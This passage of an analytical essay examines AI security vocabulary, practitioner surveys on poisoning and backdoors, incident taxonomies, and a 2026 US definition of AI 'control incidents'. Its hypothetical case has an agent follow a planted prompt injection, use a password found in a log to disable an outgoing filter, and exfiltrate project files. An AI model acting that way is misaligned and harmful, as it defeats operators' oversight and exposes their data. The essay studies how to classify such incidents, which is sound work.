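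The bodies also work at different speeds. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one recent phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. ISO began work on its standard in 2022 and published it in 2026. IsecT says a standard usually takes three years or more, in a field where risks and controls keep changing, but adds that good standards improve with each edition and can stabilise a market. A single vocabulary updated at ISO's pace would have lacked names for attacks on AI agents when people needed them, while one updated at ATLAS's pace might change the meaning of a technique within months of a contract referring to it.

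Even a single shared vocabulary would have to be translated into other languages. ISO's English title refers to "security threats and compromises", but DIN's German title replaces "compromises" with "Fehlern" (faults or errors). Unlike a compromise, which results from an attack, a fault can be accidental, and IsecT says the standard largely disregards accidents.

On balance, several vocabularies with published mappings seem the better arrangement, because most of the differences between them come from their different purposes. But besides pairing names, the mappings should give the edition of each vocabulary and state whether one term is wider than the other, narrower, or only overlaps with it. With that information, a reader of the 2025 guide would have known to check whether AML.T0018.001 still meant the same thing.

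However, mappings cannot fix bad definitions. Even with a perfect mapping, the EU's definition would still leave out tampering with finished models, and MITRE would still list poisoned training data twice. Bodies with different purposes could still agree on these few core terms, because a definition of poisoning that omits tampered models or counts the same attack twice helps neither lawyers nor security analysts.

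## 2020–2026: whether practitioners and incident records use the terms

Better definitions help only if the people who build, defend and investigate AI systems use them. In interviews and surveys, researchers have mostly asked these people which attacks worry them. The answers reveal little about the words they would choose themselves.

### Votes for names on a list

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation they spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would do the organisation most harm. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six, model inversion and backdoors four each, membership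 inference three and adversarial examples two. That makes 29 votes, although each of the 28 organisations was supposed to choose one attack.

The ten votes for poisoning don't show that anybody used the word at work, because the interviewers supplied it. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject. The result also depends on how the list divides the attacks. It cites *BadNets* as the example for both "Backdoored ML", which got four votes, and "Attacking the ML supply chain", which got none. If the interviewers had counted backdoors as poisoning, as Biggio and Roli do, poisoning might have had 14 votes.

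The study is better evidence about practitioners' awareness of attacks than about their use of the terms. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware. Most organisations said they lacked the right tools, though the paper gives the figure as 25 out of 28 in one place and 22 out of 25 in another. Both figures are more than six years old.

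### What "backdoor" meant to a developer

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, came closer to testing vocabulary, partly by accident. They interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, who described a project, drew its stages and marked where an attacker might interfere. The interviewers then showed them some attacks from the research literature. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says the pandemic forced them online, so they probably took place in 2020.)

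The interviewers used "backdoor" in the sense of *BadNets*. One participant took it to mean malicious code in the Python modules his company used, and he connected the word to those modules in his drawing. This is a normal use of "backdoor" in computer security, so he misunderstood only which field the term came from. A company that followed his reading would inspect its software libraries but not its training data.

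Other participants also understood attacks in terms of ordinary security. One described membership inference as requiring a break-in to the company's computer, although the attacker needs only the model's answers. Another, whose company let users upload images, used "poisoning" for people who might upload unsafe pictures or "try to get around something". This sounds more like evasion, unless the company also trained its model on the uploads.

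Three participants mentioned membership inference and eleven mentioned data breaches, but the two topics came up together only twice, so the participants were not simply using familiar names for unfamiliar attacks. Most had also been taught about machine learning, as 12 of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire had attended lectures or seminars on it. Fifteen people at small companies are too few to show how common these misunderstandings are, but they do show that people can know how to build a model without knowing the names of the attacks on it.

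Some companies also had defences that they did not think of as defences. One participant sent data back for retraining when the model was uncertain about it, to improve the model. Bieringer and colleagues count retraining as a technique that can make an attack harder. This company might therefore answer "no" if a survey asked whether it defended against evasion.

Larger and later studies have not concentrated on vocabulary either. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and used statistical tests to find out what influenced their concern about attacks. Such a questionnaire can't show whether two people who tick "poisoning" have the same attack in mind. In 2026 *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reported new interviews with industry professionals, designed to test four hypotheses about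 how people's backgrounds affect their worries, their use of hacking competitions to learn about attacks, their companies' security policies, and the influence of time, money and ethics. A fairly simple way to test vocabulary directly would be to describe several attacks without naming them and ask each person for a name.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Practitioners may also have little use for the terms because they rarely see the attacks that researchers study. Apruzzese and colleagues argued this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real-world attack.

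*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their argument to network intrusion detectors. An outsider cannot see such a detector's gradients and usually can't query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so the attacker cannot change them freely. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. This point supports the paper's own case against spending much on defences. A failure to find gradient-based attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals don't publish their methods and a victim may never learn how the attacker chose an input.

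Attacks without gradients do happen. A participant from a cybersecurity company told Bieringer and colleagues that common criminals were exploiting gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud, and probably didn't know that adversarial machine learning existed. A researcher might call this evasion, but the victim would presumably record it as fraud. Someone who searched those records for "evasion" would find nothing and might conclude that nobody attacks such systems.

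*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners' low or moderate concern about attacks could be justified, because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. If so, practitioners had little reason to learn the vocabulary.

### What incident records classify

Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register flaws in machine-learning systems with CVE, so that everyone could refer to a flaw by the same number. They did not know how to score the flaws' severity. As in the Proofpoint case, people can use a CVE number to identify a flaw and still disagree about what to call the attack.

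Schemes for recording AI incidents often group them by broader categories before naming the attack. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, reproduce a 2021 white paper's division of incidents into unintentional ones, such as user error, and intentional ones. The intentional examples include backdoors, trojans and data poisoning as separate items, although the three overlap.

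In the NIST presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) sorts incidents by the AI's role. The AI may have been the victim or target, or it may have deceived somebody, for instance by writing a phishing email for an attacker or acting as a decoy for a defender. An investigator can often identify the role without knowing the technique. But an AI can have both roles in one incident, as when a hijacked agent sends a fraudulent email.

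Technique is harder to establish because, as Turri (2026) points out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, investigators struggle to determine the cause of an AI system's behaviour from what they can observe. Turri recommends linking incident reports to registers of AI systems and learning from cybersecurity, which has unique identifiers and standardised vocabularies.

A standard vocabulary would still need testing, to see whether two people give the same incident the same label. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

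κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two analysts each label 90 of 100 incidents "prompt injection" and ten "jailbreak", and agree on 88 of them. That sounds impressive, but if they had distributed those labels at random they would have agreed on about 82, so κ is only 0.33.

Bieringer and colleagues report a κ of 0.71 for their own labelling of interview passages. Two researchers agreed on 989 labels and disagreed on 136, which is also 88% agreement. They had discussed and revised their list of labels beforehand. The result can't be applied to security incidents, but publishers of incident records could report the same statistic.

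### NIST's workshop on incidents

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, partly to explore definitions and a taxonomy. More than 400 people took part, and NIST summarised the results in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, the discussions covered consistent terminology for classifying incidents, common formats for reporting them, and many other needs, such as better monitoring and contracts that require suppliers to report incidents.

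At the workshop, NIST presented slides titled *AI Incident Management*, which describe two lines of work, one on cyberattacks on AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST may divide SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, in the same way. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

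The division does not fit some of NIST's own terms well. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies a jailbreak as an attack on an AI system, which suggests Part A, but lists the attacker's objective as misuse, which suggests Part B. Unless the new guide specifies which part takes priority, two organisations could both follow NIST and still file the same jailbreak under different parts.

### The "control incident"

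On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, explains the document's main new term, "SI control incident", in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence". An event counts as one if

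- one or more agents take significant actions;
- the actions are uninstructed; and
- they compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or to keep humans in charge.

An event that falls short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a "near-miss". In a cybersecurity incident the system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both, for example when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. A control incident need not involve hacking; an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment.

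The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports the same definition as Green, in which "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. Actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor therefore count as instructed and fall outside the term. MeriTalk's account of NIST's plans uses "unintended", which has a different meaning. If a planted email makes an agent forward a user's invoices, the operator did not intend this action, but an adversary instructed it.

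The exclusion is useful in practice because the causes need different remedies. After a prompt injection, the operator can remove the hostile text and restrict what the agent may do with outside documents. If the agent broke the rules without such text, the operator may have to change its training. Green notes that, under the practices, the new training should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

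### An injection followed by an escape

Some incidents have both causes. Suppose a company tests an agent on a long programming task. The agent is allowed to read a collection of web pages, but a filter blocks all outgoing messages. One page contains a planted instruction to send the project's files to a stranger. The agent tries, and the filter stops it. The agent then finds an administrator's password in a log, uses it to switch off the filter, and sends the files.

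An adversary directed the agent to send the files, so sending them is not a control incident. Nobody told the agent to use the password or switch off the filter, so if each action counts separately, switching off the filter was a control incident. But Green also describes the exclusion as covering actions "produced by" a prompt injection, and the agent would have had no reason to touch the filter without the planted text. On that reading, the whole episode falls outside the definition.

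Counting each action separately seems the better interpretation. Suppose that, without any planted page, the operator had asked the agent to send the files to a colleague, and the agent had switched off the filter to do so. That would plainly be a control incident, even though the operator had set the goal. An operator's order to reach a goal does not cover every means of reaching it, and there is no obvious reason why an attacker's order should cover more. Under this interpretation, the company should record both a prompt injection and a control incident, and link the two.

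The classification also depends on what investigators find. Until someone discovers the planted page, the agent appears to have sent the files on its own initiative. If the cause is a backdoor, investigators may never find it, and the record will still describe an attack as a control incident. The recommended practices include keeping the model's weights, logs and reasoning traces, which would at least let someone correct the label later.

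In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion one of the document's blind spots. A company whose files have been sent to a stranger needs help whether or not somebody instructed the agent. This is a fair objection to the guidance's scope, but less so to the definition, since prompt injection already has a name. His firm also stands to gain if companies monitor agents more closely.

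He mentions a harder case, in which the models had been told they were in an offline simulation but Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet. If an operator tells an agent to break into a simulated company and the company turns out to be real, the agent has followed its instructions. The break-in might therefore not count as a control incident, despite the harm to the company.

### "Super intelligence" in official documents

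The October practices use "SI" because President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in reports, websites and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits, but they do not have to change older documents.

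The order renames artificial intelligence without changing what the term covers. It defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That includes machine-based systems that make predictions or decisions for objectives set by people, so the spam filter SpamBayes would probably qualify. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word usually refers elsewhere to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The scope may still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

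Translation makes the confusion worse. A Russian news report on the October practices, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), translates the term as "сверхинтеллект", the ordinary Russian word for superhuman intelligence. A reader who saw only the translated title of the practices would think they applied to machines more intelligent than people. The report does explain that the agencies chose the term because of the order, which it identifies as number 14434.

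The change also splits related documents between two search terms. NIST's web page calls the May event a workshop on "AI Incident Management", while the report on it uses "SI Incident Management". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Vanguard USA refers to the White House's 2025 "SI Action Plan", but ExecutiveGov uses its original name, the "AI Action Plan". Even new documents require a search for both terms, because some agencies were still using "AI" in December 2026, according to Giella.

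Anyone who cites these documents should keep the title as printed and add the date and report number. "IR 8621" and "SP 800-61" contain neither abbreviation, so they still work whichever term an agency prefers. But the number of NIST's taxonomy of attacks begins with "AI 100-2", so the next edition will have a different number if NIST applies the order to document numbers as well.
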